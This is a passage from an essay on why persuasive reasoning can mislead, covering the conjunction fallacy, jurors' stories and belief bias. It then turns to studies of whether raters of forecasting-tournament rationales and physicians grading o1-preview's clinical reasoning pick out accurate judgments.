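People often violate this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this error the conjunction fallacy. Their most famous example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

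Perhaps these students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by rewording the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was an active feminist. A smaller share of people then made the error, but 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

The researchers also asked 58 students which of two arguments about Linda was more convincing. One was that she was more likely to be a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and some bank tellers are not feminists. The other was that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument is invalid, but 65% of the students found it more convincing. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to grading reasoning for plausibility.

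Readers did better on a problem about dice. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and people could bet that a particular sequence would appear somewhere in 20 rolls. Most people, including 65% of those playing for real money, preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR, apparently because its share of greens was closer to the die's. But GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so it can't be more likely to appear. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students an argument for each choice, 76% picked the valid one. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 35% of real-money players who didn't choose GRGRRR, because the two tests used different students and slightly different questions. Tversky and Kahneman think that games of chance and bets encourage people to consider the possible outcomes, whereas a personality sketch encourages them to look for a match.

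Adding a cause or motive can make an event seem more likely, much as resemblance does. One problem described Mr. P., a secretive importer under police investigation, and asked students to rank several possible findings by likelihood. Half saw "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" on the list. The other half saw the same statement with "to prevent him from talking to the police" added. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second, even though the statement without a motive includes killings for any reason.

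Professional forecasters made the same error. At a 1982 congress in Istanbul, some of the 115 participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the forecasters' estimates for the combination were too close to the chance of a suspension if there were an invasion. If an invasion had a 2% chance and would lead to a suspension 25% of the time, the chance of both would be 0.5%, and the chance of a suspension for any reason would be at least that high. A forecaster who starts from 25% and adjusts downward may well stop too soon, while one who never thinks of Poland has no such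 high number to start from.

The rule applies to details that are themselves guesses. Readers go wrong when they treat a plausible guess as evidence for the conclusion. If Russia had actually invaded Poland, forecasters would have been right to raise their estimates, just as the clinician was right about the professor's broken leg. The probability of a whole story also differs from the probability of its ending. If a forecast has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the full forecast has only a 33% chance of coming true, but the predicted result could still come about some other way.

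### Jurors choose among stories

Jurors hear evidence out of order, with gaps and contradictions, and have to work out what happened. According to *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987), they do this by building a story from the evidence and their own knowledge. The story connects the facts through people's goals and the causes of events, and jurors then look for the verdict that best matches it. In an earlier interview study, Pennington and Hastie had found that jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories, but did not differ in how they understood the verdict options. In another study, participants tended to say they recognized sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including some that had never been part of the evidence.

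People could decide on a verdict first and then make up a story to justify it. To test whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and then 50 for the defense. They changed only the order of each side's statements, which followed either the original events (story order) or the witnesses' testimony at the trial (witness order). The table shows the share of students who voted guilty.

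| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Given the same 100 statements, 78% of students voted to convict when only the prosecution's case was easy to follow as a story, and 31% did when only the defense's was. This shows that how easy an account is to follow can change how persuasive it is, even when the evidence stays the same. The experiment doesn't show that stories made the students less accurate, because nobody knows which verdict was right.

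Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, say that a juror is more likely to accept a story, and to feel confident in it, if it covers most of the evidence and is coherent. A coherent story has no contradictions, has all the parts a story should have, and fits what the juror knows about what typically happens. Jurors are also more confident when no other coherent story is available. These are sensible standards for working out what happened, but they don't include base rates separately, so a base rate can affect the judgment only through the juror's sense of what is typical.

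A juror's confidence depends partly on the story the other side tells. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes unpublished experiments in which 42% to 45% of mock jurors voted to convict when the defense told no story, and 48% to 54% when it told a weak one. The difference could be chance, but the weak story didn't help the defense. In another experiment, the conviction rate was 75% when an opening statement previewed the prosecution's story and 40% when it previewed the defense's.

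### Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely

People also become more confident in a possibility after they explain it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) credits the first demonstration to a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues. Participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or donated to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought the patient was more likely to do it. Other researchers found the same effect for elections and sports results, and in one study people were still more confident in a theory they had explained a week earlier.

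Derek Koehler (1991) reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and argued that the effect occurs because people explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how well it would account for the evidence. Meanwhile, they interpret unclear evidence in its favor and neglect other possibilities. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it, even if they don't write an explanation. Following someone else's argument to its conclusion seems to be such a task.

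Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, studied people who received explanations from others. Across five experiments, an explanation increased people's confidence in the claim and affected how reliable they thought the explainer was. The increase in confidence was larger when the explainer was unreliable. Some of this may be reasonable, since someone who can explain a claim may know more about it. That reason doesn't apply to the participants in Ross's experiment, who invented the explanations themselves and learned nothing new about the patient.

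Explaining a different outcome reduces the effect. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain the opposite result, but Hirt and Markman found in three experiments that explaining any plausible alternative also worked. Considering one alternative seemed to prompt people to think of others. In the third experiment, the benefit depended on people finding the alternative plausible, so a token objection may not help much.

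### What the reader already believes

Readers differ in what they consider typical, so the same story can convince one reader and not another. Hastie and Pennington use this to interpret reactions to the 1995 acquittal of O.J. Simpson, the former football star accused of murdering his ex-wife and her friend. The defense claimed that a racist detective had planted evidence. Hastie and Pennington suggest that Black Americans found this more plausible than white Americans did because many more of them had experienced police bigotry or knew someone who had. They call this explanation speculative, but if it is right, both groups may have reasoned well.

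Prior beliefs can also lead people to see evidence that isn't there. In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman studied the Draw-a-Person test, in which a clinician interprets a patient's drawing of a person. Clinicians reported, for example, that suspicious patients tended to draw unusual eyes, although research had given little support to such signs. The Chapmans showed undergraduates drawings labeled with the supposed artists' symptoms, but assigned the labels so that the symptoms were unrelated to the features of the drawings. The students still reported many of the same associations as the clinicians, including the one between suspicion and eyes. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation.

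In 1969 the Chapmans examined how clinicians used the Rorschach inkblot test to identify homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classified as a disorder. The signs clinicians most often reported matched popular stereotypes but had not held up in research. Clinicians seldom mentioned two signs that research had supported but that had no obvious connection with homosexuality. Undergraduates given made-up cases also "saw" the stereotyped signs, and they tended to miss the other two even when the Chapmans had built a real association into the cases. Clinical experience could therefore strengthen a false belief, because clinicians would seem to see it confirmed in patient after patient. If several experts agree that an explanation is convincing, they may share the same stereotype.

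People are also more likely to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard tested this in 1983 with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises lead to a conclusion. They told participants to accept a conclusion only if it followed logically from the premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, and therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were a cigarette.

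| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

Participants accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Validity raised acceptance by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but by only 18 when it was believable. Evans and his colleagues considered that people might examine an argument closely only if they disagree with its conclusion. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit disputed this in 2010, arguing that people are simply more willing to accept any believable conclusion. On either account, people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

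A reader who only wants to know whether the conclusion is true is right to use what they already know, which may include the base rate. But a grade that mostly reflects what the reader already believed adds little information about the reasoning, and if that belief is wrong, the grade will be wrong in the same direction.

### Do people really neglect base rates?

Critics have argued since the 1980s that these experiments exaggerate the problem. In 1996 Jonathan Koehler (not the Koehler who wrote the review of explanation effects above) concluded from a survey of the research that people seldom ignore base rates completely. How much weight they give them depends on how the task presents the information. The results for the engineers and lawyers are consistent with this, since the averages of 50% and 55% were too close together but the difference was statistically significant. Koehler also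 objected that a base rate isn't automatically the right starting point for a particular case. Unlike Jack's sketch, which was supposedly drawn at random, a lawyer's client or a doctor's patient is rarely a random pick.

Gigerenzer became the best-known critic of the work of Kahneman, Tversky and others, which he summed up as a list of so-called biases and a set of heuristics offered to explain them (Gigerenzer, 1991). In 1988 he and two colleagues repeated the engineers and lawyers experiment but let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves. Participants who could see that the draw was random gave the base rate much more weight. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems like the one about the patient in the clinic. About 16% of answers followed Bayes' rule when the information came as percentages, and about 46% did when it came as counts, such as 18 ill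 people among the 116 who fit the profile.

Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students made the error of giving a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made the error, and this fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Counts make it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Even with counts, though, some students made the error, and more than half of the answers in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's study were wrong.

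Gigerenzer and other critics also question whether participants in the Linda experiment made a mistake. In everyday English, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "easy to believe", and "feminist bank teller" describes Linda better than "bank teller" does. Tversky and Kahneman accept that it is more informative, but they note that 56% of people still chose it when asked which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10. If the critics are right about the word, the experiment is weaker evidence that people misjudge probability, but stronger evidence that what people find plausible doesn't follow the rules of probability. The second point matters more for grading reasoning by how plausible it sounds.

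Research on persuasion gives a different reason for doubt, because statistics often persuade people at least as well as stories do. In a 1997 meta-analysis of experiments comparing the two, Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss found a small advantage for statistics. In 2015, Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Traci Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes were more persuasive when emotional involvement was high, as with a severe threat to health, and statistics were more persuasive when it was low.

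These results contradict the general claim that stories are more persuasive than statistics. But the persuasion studies usually compare a story and a statistic that support the same claim, such as that people should get vaccinated. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, the description suggests one answer and the base rate another, and people have to combine them. Someone can find "40% of patients improved" more persuasive than one patient's recovery and still neglect the 40% when predicting whether a patient they have just read about will improve.

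### When the story wins

A story is most likely to mislead readers when they see it alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave the Linda problem to doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability. When the two critical statements were scattered among six others, 85% ranked "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller", about the same share as among students with no training. Training did help when the comparison was obvious. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements directly, 36% made the error. Medical knowledge didn't prevent it either, as an average of 91% of physicians made the same error about patients' symptoms. People reading a forecast rarely have a version of the outcome without the story to compare it with.

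A base rate also carries more weight when it suggests a cause. In a 1977 experiment by Icek Ajzen, participants predicted whether a student had passed an exam. They gave the overall pass rate more weight when it showed how hard the exam was than when it only reflected how a researcher had chosen the sample. A bare percentage is easy to leave out because it plays no part in the account of the case. Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger (2017) report that in their previous research, numerical base rates had no effect on how well people thought a hypothesis explained the facts. A writer can therefore make a base rate more persuasive by explaining why the outcome is common or rare, and a reader may underrate a sound statistic that comes without an explanation.

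A story is also more convincing if it agrees with what the reader already believes, if the subject is emotional, or if nobody has offered a plausible alternative. All three may be true in a dispute over a medical diagnosis. They are much less likely to apply to a forecast of next year's wheat harvest, where a reader probably has no strong feelings and expects to see figures for past years.

Preferring the story reduces accuracy only when the story and the base rate point to different answers. Kahneman and Tversky gave people five sketches of schoolboys and asked what each was now studying in graduate school. People's likelihood rankings correlated .62 with the estimated base rates for the boy who best fit business administration, a popular field, but −.35 for the boy who best fit computer science, which had few students at the time. People ranked the fields by fit in both cases, so whether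 their rankings agreed with the base rates depended on how common the best-fitting field was.

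## Do people who grade written reasoning pick out the accurate judgments?

The experiments on stories and base rates show what people find convincing, but most used invented problems. To test whether readers prefer the reasoning behind accurate judgments, researchers need many real judgments, each with a written explanation, a rating of that explanation and a known outcome. Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the best probabilities for future events, are one of the few sources of such data.

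*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the written rationales from one large tournament and repeated the main tests on a second set of forecasts. It compared readers' ratings of the rationales with scores from a statistical rule, much as Meehl compared clinicians with formulas.

### The tournament and its rationales

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored the tournament, ACE, from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for political, economic and security events, and could revise them until a question closed. The organizers encouraged them to explain their forecasts in writing. One forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, and wrote that time was running out and that Kim had not signaled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

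Many of the 424,764 rationales contained no reasoning. The stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appeared more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues kept only each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

They measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the crowd, meaning the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people:

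accuracy of a forecast = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

A positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd. If the crowd's forecast is 30%, the forecaster's is 10% and the event doesn't happen, the result is 0.09 − 0.01, or 0.08. Comparing forecasters with the crowd accounts for some questions being harder than others. About 43% of the forecasts beat the crowd and 48% did worse.

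A second measure compares a person's Brier scores with those of everyone else who answered the same questions, and averages the result over all the questions that person answered in a season. Karvetski and colleagues calculated the main correlations from 1,770 results, counting each person once per season and including only people who had written usable rationales on at least ten questions.

### Sixty patterns and a composite score

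Before the main analysis, the researchers listed sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted whether each would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then read each rationale together with the question and the forecaster's probability, and scored every pattern 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. Some of the patterns correspond closely to the contrast between stories and base rates:

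- Statistical Reasoning: the forecaster uses past events or data, for example by taking a base rate from a comparison class.
- Inside View: the forecaster considers only the present situation and ignores precedent.
- Causal Reasoning: the forecaster identifies something that will drive the outcome and connects it clearly to the forecast.

GPT-4o found Causal Reasoning in 77% of the rationales, which explained what might cause or prevent the event. It found Statistical Reasoning in 19%, which used data on how often such events happen.

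Karvetski and colleagues combined the scores using LASSO, a form of regression that weights each pattern and drops those that add too little to the prediction. They fitted the weights to the accuracy of some forecasts and tested the composite score on others. The composite correlated .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and .51 with people's accuracy over a season. The corresponding correlations for a composite of older text-analysis measures, such as counts of emotional words, were .06 and .39.

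In both versions, the pattern with the largest positive weight was Forecast and Rationale Align, which is present when the probability matches what the text implies. In the version for single forecasts, the largest negative weight was for Extreme Confidence, which covers statements that something definitely will or will not happen. But a similar pattern, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible, had a positive weight. When patterns overlap this much, a regression can divide the weight between them in odd ways, so it is risky to draw conclusions from any one weight.

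The composite was also much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. On average, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. From there to the highest group, accuracy improved very little.

Unlike a word count, GPT-4o's scores, and therefore the composite, depend on how the questions are asked. When Karvetski and colleagues rescored 500 rationales by asking about each pattern separately, only 60% of the scores matched those GPT-4o gave when it saw all sixty patterns together. Asked only whether the forecast and rationale were misaligned, GPT-4o found a clear mismatch in 497 of the 500. With the full list, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced similar results, which correlated .15 with the accuracy of single forecasts and .54 with people's accuracy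 over a season.

### What happened when forecasters rated the rationales

In the last season, the organizers showed some of the rationales as tips to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated each one's usefulness from 1 to 5. These raters had already forecast the same questions, and they saw each rationale without its probability.

The rating scale referred to CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the Good Judgment Project, the team that ran both platforms and won the tournament. The C stands for comparison classes, which provide base rates, and the M for mathematical and statistical models. Other letters cover adjusting to new evidence, learning from errors, identifying the key players, and considering other perspectives and unlikely events. A rationale deserved a 5 if it was "Extremely Useful" and integrated the checklist very well. The raters therefore had explicit instructions to value base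 rates, and they were experienced forecasters.

Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales on 87 questions. To compare fairly over time, they fitted the composite to the first three seasons only. The table shows how strongly the average rating and the composite correlated with accuracy.

| Accuracy of | Average rating | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (5,190) | .07 | .23 |
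| Forecasters over the season (141) | .40 | .50 |

The ratings explained about half of one percent of the variance in the accuracy of single forecasts, and the composite explained about 5%. Across the lowest third of ratings, accuracy rose from 0.10 worse than the crowd to 0.05 worse. In the middle and top thirds, higher-rated rationales did not come with better forecasts, so choosing the best-rated rationale over an average one did not improve accuracy.

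Ratings were far more informative about people. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, a forecaster's average rating correlated .40 with their accuracy for the season. The composite correlated .50, but with so few forecasters the difference could be chance. The difference was clearer when the analysis included everyone with at least one rated rationale. For those 409 forecasters, the correlations were .26 for the ratings and .42 for the composite.

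### How much of this is noise?

No measure can correlate highly with the accuracy of single forecasts, because chance determines so much of each score. A well-reasoned forecast will sometimes score worse than a poorly reasoned one.

Averaging over many forecasts removes much of this noise. If a perfect measure of forecasting skill correlates r with the score on one forecast, and luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next, its correlation with the average of n forecasts is:

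√(n × r² / (1 + (n − 1) × r²))

If a measure of skill correlates at .20 with accuracy on a single forecast, it correlates at .82 with average accuracy over 50 forecasts. The measure is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from noise in the outcomes.

The tournament showed a similar pattern. Karvetski and colleagues compared the composite with other ways of predicting accuracy from one season to the next. Their measure of season accuracy also took account of how many questions people answered. Accuracy in the previous season, usually the best predictor, correlated .70 with accuracy over the new season but only .13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. The composite correlated .55 with season accuracy and .16 with the accuracy of single forecasts. So .16 is a respectable correlation for single forecasts, and the ratings' .07 is not quite as weak as it looks.

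Noise doesn't explain why the ratings did worse than the composite, though, since both faced the same 5,190 outcomes. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain much of the gap either. Individual raters did disagree a lot. Their average kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .24, and two raters' scores for the same rationales correlated .33 on average. But each rationale had about 11 ratings, and averaging cancels out much of the disagreement. The standard formula for the reliability of an average gives:

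(11 × .33) / (1 + 10 × .33) ≈ .84

Correcting for the remaining unreliability would raise the correlation with accuracy only from .07 to about .08. So the raters as a group had a fairly stable idea of what makes a good rationale, but it had little to do with whether the forecast was accurate. On the same assumptions, a single rater's scores would have had a correlation with accuracy of only about .04.

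The comparison was unfair to the raters in two ways. GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability but the raters didn't, and the composite's most heavily weighted pattern depends on comparing that probability with the text, so some of the composite's advantage must come from this extra information. The organizers had also asked the raters about usefulness rather than accuracy, and a long list of relevant facts can be useful even if its author drew the wrong conclusion from it. The raters also had their own forecasts and may have found a rationale more useful if they already agreed with it. The analysis doesn't separate agreement from quality.

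The researchers tried to improve a crowd forecast by using scores to select which forecasts to include. They took the first thirty forecasts on a question, kept the ten or twenty that scored highest on some measure, and combined those. The crowd forecast improved most clearly when they selected people by either past accuracy or average composite score. Selecting individual forecasts by the composite scores of their rationales helped little. It removed some weak forecasts but did little to separate the rest, and the median is not very sensitive to a few weak forecasts.

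### What the raters rewarded

The text of the rationales predicted their ratings well but accuracy poorly. Predictions from a model that used the patterns and the length of the rationale correlated .74 with the average rating. The strongest single predictors were a pattern called Fact Based, for rationales that consist mostly of verifiable facts, at .64, and the square root of the word count, at .62. In the same sample, the length measure correlated −.03 with accuracy.

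Raters mostly preferred the kinds of reasoning that went with accurate judgments. They tended to give higher ratings to concrete reasoning and to rationales that considered how much time was left, and lower ratings to gut feelings, oversimplification and vague generalities, and accuracy followed the same pattern. Across all the features, the correlation between the strength of a feature's link to ratings and the strength of its link to accuracy was .45.

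The raters' main mistake was giving features the wrong weight. Karvetski and colleagues ran two regressions on the same features, one to predict ratings and the other to predict accuracy, and the two sets of weights correlated at only .06. Length had the largest weight for ratings but a small negative weight for accuracy. Extreme Confidence had the largest weight for accuracy, and it was negative, but the feature had almost no weight for ratings. Overlooking it matters because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily.

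The lens model gives a rough estimate of how much the weights mattered. The composite correlated .23 with accuracy, and the ratings correlated .74 with the best model of them. If the raters' departures from that model carried no information, as is typical in other studies of judgment, their accuracy was G × .23 × .74, where G measures how well their weights matched the ideal ones. Their accuracy was .07, so G was about .41. With ideal weights and the same inconsistency, they would have reached .17. Poor weights therefore reduced their accuracy more than inconsistency did, although part of the loss arose because they couldn't see the probabilities.

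### Did the raters prefer stories to base rates?

The fitted weights for individual patterns offer the most direct evidence on this question. The table below compares the model of ratings with the two versions of the composite. A zero means that LASSO dropped the pattern. The outcomes are on different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Pattern | Ratings | Accuracy of single forecasts | Accuracy of forecasters |
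|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Based | .133 | 0 | 0 |
| Best Practices (past trends, precedents) | .022 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical Reasoning | 0 | .001 | .001 |
| Causal Reasoning | 0 | −.003 | −.010 |
| Inside View | 0 | 0 | −.027 |
| Simplification Bias | 0 | −.005 | −.036 |
| Extreme Confidence | 0 | −.019 | 0 |

Although the checklist began with comparison classes, raters gave no separate credit for statistical reasoning and no separate penalty for ignoring precedent. The closest to an exception is Best Practices, which covers the use of past trends, the last time an event occurred, and historical precedents. Its weight in the model was about an eighth of the weight for length, which was .179.

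The zero means that, among equally long and equally factual rationales, statistical reasoning added nothing detectable to the rating. Including a base rate could still have raised a rating, because a rationale with one is likely to contain more facts and more words, and it would have received credit for those.

Causal reasoning also has a weight of zero, so these raters showed no special liking for causal explanations, which doesn't fit the idea that readers reward stories. They liked facts and length, whether the facts formed a story or a statistical argument. Since four times as many rationales contained causal reasoning as statistical reasoning, a grader who is indifferent between the two will still select mostly causal explanations.

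The raters apparently lost little accuracy on single forecasts by overlooking base rates, because the composite also gave Statistical Reasoning almost no weight and Inside View none. The effect was larger over a season. Inside View had the third-largest negative weight in the composite for forecasters, after Simplification Bias and a mismatch between forecast and rationale. Scores from an older program that detects comparison classes correlated .28 with forecasters' accuracy, more than any of the other older measures, but at most .03 with the accuracy of single forecasts. People who habitually consult precedent seem to be better forecasters, but the presence of a precedent in one rationale does little to predict that forecast's accuracy.

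All of these weights are correlational. The model of ratings gives a positive weight to Forecast and Rationale Align, which raters couldn't have assessed without seeing the forecast, so it must have been correlated with something else they noticed. An experiment would be needed to find out what happens when people start using more base rates in their rationales.

The tournament's organizers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, which covered comparison classes and warned against overconfidence and neglecting base rates. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained forecasters with 199 untrained ones, all newcomers in their season. The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0, and scored higher on Statistical Reasoning, Best Practices and Fact Based even after adjusting for length, but their accuracy was almost identical to the untrained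 group's. The trained forecasters seemed more accurate in the second season, as an earlier analysis of the tournament had also found, but the difference in this sample was not statistically significant and did not last.

A reader who shared the tournament raters' preferences would probably have graded the trained group higher, because its rationales were longer and more factual. But a comparison of about 400 people did not detect any improvement in the group's forecasts. People can learn to write down the signs of good reasoning without becoming detectably better at forecasting.

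### A second set of forecasts

The ratings did better in the researchers' final study, which used a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on teamwork. Participants forecast quantities instead of yes-or-no events. For each quantity, they gave a middle estimate and the values they thought the result had a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Without using a checklist, other participants rated each rationale from 1 to 5 for how much it helped them update their own forecasts. After excluding short rationales and those with fewer than three ratings, Karvetski and colleagues had 42,809 to analyze.

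The questions resolved in the summer of 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so GPT-4o couldn't have learned the outcomes during training. It could have learned the outcomes of the earlier tournament's questions, and might have given better scores to rationales that turned out to be right. The researchers also applied the old composite without refitting it.

| Accuracy of | Average rating | Composite |
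|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (42,809) | .19 | .16 |
| Forecasters (2,221) | .33 | .46 |

For single forecasts, the ratings predicted accuracy slightly but significantly better than the composite did. They were also informative throughout their range, and forecasts with very good ratings tended to be more accurate than those with fairly good ones. The composite was again informative mainly among low-scoring forecasts.

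The composite was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its weights came from a different kind of forecast made more than a decade earlier. Even so, the result rules out any general claim that readers can't recognize accurate forecasts from their rationales. It may be better to ask whether a rationale helps readers make their own forecasts than how well it follows a checklist. The type of forecast may also matter, because a numerical estimate can be wrong by a little or a lot, while a yes-or-no outcome gives much less information about how good a probability was. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible.

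Raters again tended to prefer longer reasoning. The square root of the word count correlated .53 with the ratings, more than any of the reasoning patterns did, and Fact Based was next at .43. Predictions from a model fitted to the first tournament's ratings correlated .54 with the new ratings, so the two groups of raters had similar tastes even though they had different instructions and read about different questions.

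### Physicians grade a model's reasoning

The tournament raters judged reasoning by people. Some of the best evidence about reasoning by models comes from medicine, where physicians have compared models' written reasoning with that of other physicians. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and has since replaced.

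One experiment tested o1-preview on 20 virtual patients from a teaching course. At each of four stages, from the patient's arrival to the test results, the model summarized the case, ranked the possible diagnoses and justified the ranking. Two physicians scored the 80 responses on R-IDEA, a ten-point scale for written clinical reasoning, and gave 78 of them full marks. In an earlier study of the same cases, full marks went to 47 of 80 responses from GPT-4, an older model, 28 of 80 from senior physicians and 16 of 72 from physicians in training.

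The two graders gave the same score to 79 of the 80 responses, with a kappa of .89, much higher than the .24 in the forecasting tournament. This suggests that a detailed scale can make graders much more consistent. But graders can agree on scores even when the scale is a poor measure of accuracy.

For each of the same cases, physicians had previously listed the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which a doctor must consider because overlooking them would be dangerous. At the first stage, o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of these diagnoses. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, the senior physicians or the trainees, despite the large differences in their reasoning scores. But with only 16 to 18 responses in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

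In a separate experiment, o1-preview read short primary care cases and estimated the chance that the patient had a disease, before a test and after a positive or negative result. Brodeur and colleagues compared its estimates with ranges that an expert panel had drawn from published research, and with estimates from GPT-4 and 553 clinicians. The table gives median estimates from an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024).

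| Case | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischemia, after a positive test | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 70% |
| Urinary infection, before the test | 0–1% | 15% | 25.6% | 20% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive test | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

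o1-preview was almost exactly right about breast cancer and much better than the others on cardiac ischemia, but it greatly overestimated pneumonia and urinary infection. Bayes' rule helps to show what went wrong in the last case. At the top of the reference ranges, a positive test raises the chance of a urinary infection from 1% to 8.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 9. Starting from o1-preview's 15%, a test of that strength would give about 61%. Its actual estimate of 90% implies that the test multiplies the odds by about 51. It began with a base rate that was far too high and then also treated the test as much stronger evidence than it was.

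The published paper describes o1-preview's estimates as only modestly better than GPT-4's overall, but on the reasoning scale o1-preview received full marks for 98% of its responses, compared with 59% for GPT-4. A reader who saw only the reasoning scores could not have known that o1-preview's estimate for urinary infection was at least fifteen times too high.

The two results come from different patients and different tasks, and R-IDEA doesn't require a numerical probability. A physician can explain a ranking of diagnoses very well without knowing exactly how common each one is. o1-preview got better grades than the clinicians, and its average error was also smaller on 11 of the 12 estimates for the four diseases in the earlier version of the paper. But nearly every response reached the top of the scale, and the scale doesn't measure the error in the base rate.

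Other scales in the study may have favored o1-preview because long answers can collect more points on them, as the tournament data would lead us to expect. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that also appeared as a letter on the website of *Science*, allenlimd examined the patient-management cases, where o1-preview scored 89% and physicians with conventional resources scored 34%. One question awarded 19 points across 22 items for investigating weight loss and took nothing off for unnecessary tests. Elsewhere in the study, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for a patient with Crohn's disease, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still called the plan helpful.

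allenlimd also observes that o1-preview's lead was largest on this additive scale and small or absent on tasks that required a more focused judgment, such as estimating probabilities. That pattern fits the explanation, but the experiments also differed in their cases, their graders and their comparison groups. Most of the physicians' scores came from earlier studies, so differences between groups of graders could account for some of the gap.

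The experiment with real patients avoided most of these problems. Two physicians compared lists of up to five diagnoses for 76 emergency patients with what the patients turned out to have, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each list. On arrival, when little information was available, the newer o1 model's list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two senior physicians. By admission, the figures were 81.6% for the model and 78.9% and 69.7% for the senior physicians. As Gustavo Carneiro noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the experiment tested second opinions rather than real-time decisions. The results are good evidence that the model was accurate, but they don't show that graders can recognize accuracy from written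 reasoning, because the graders saw only the diagnoses and had the final answer to compare them with.

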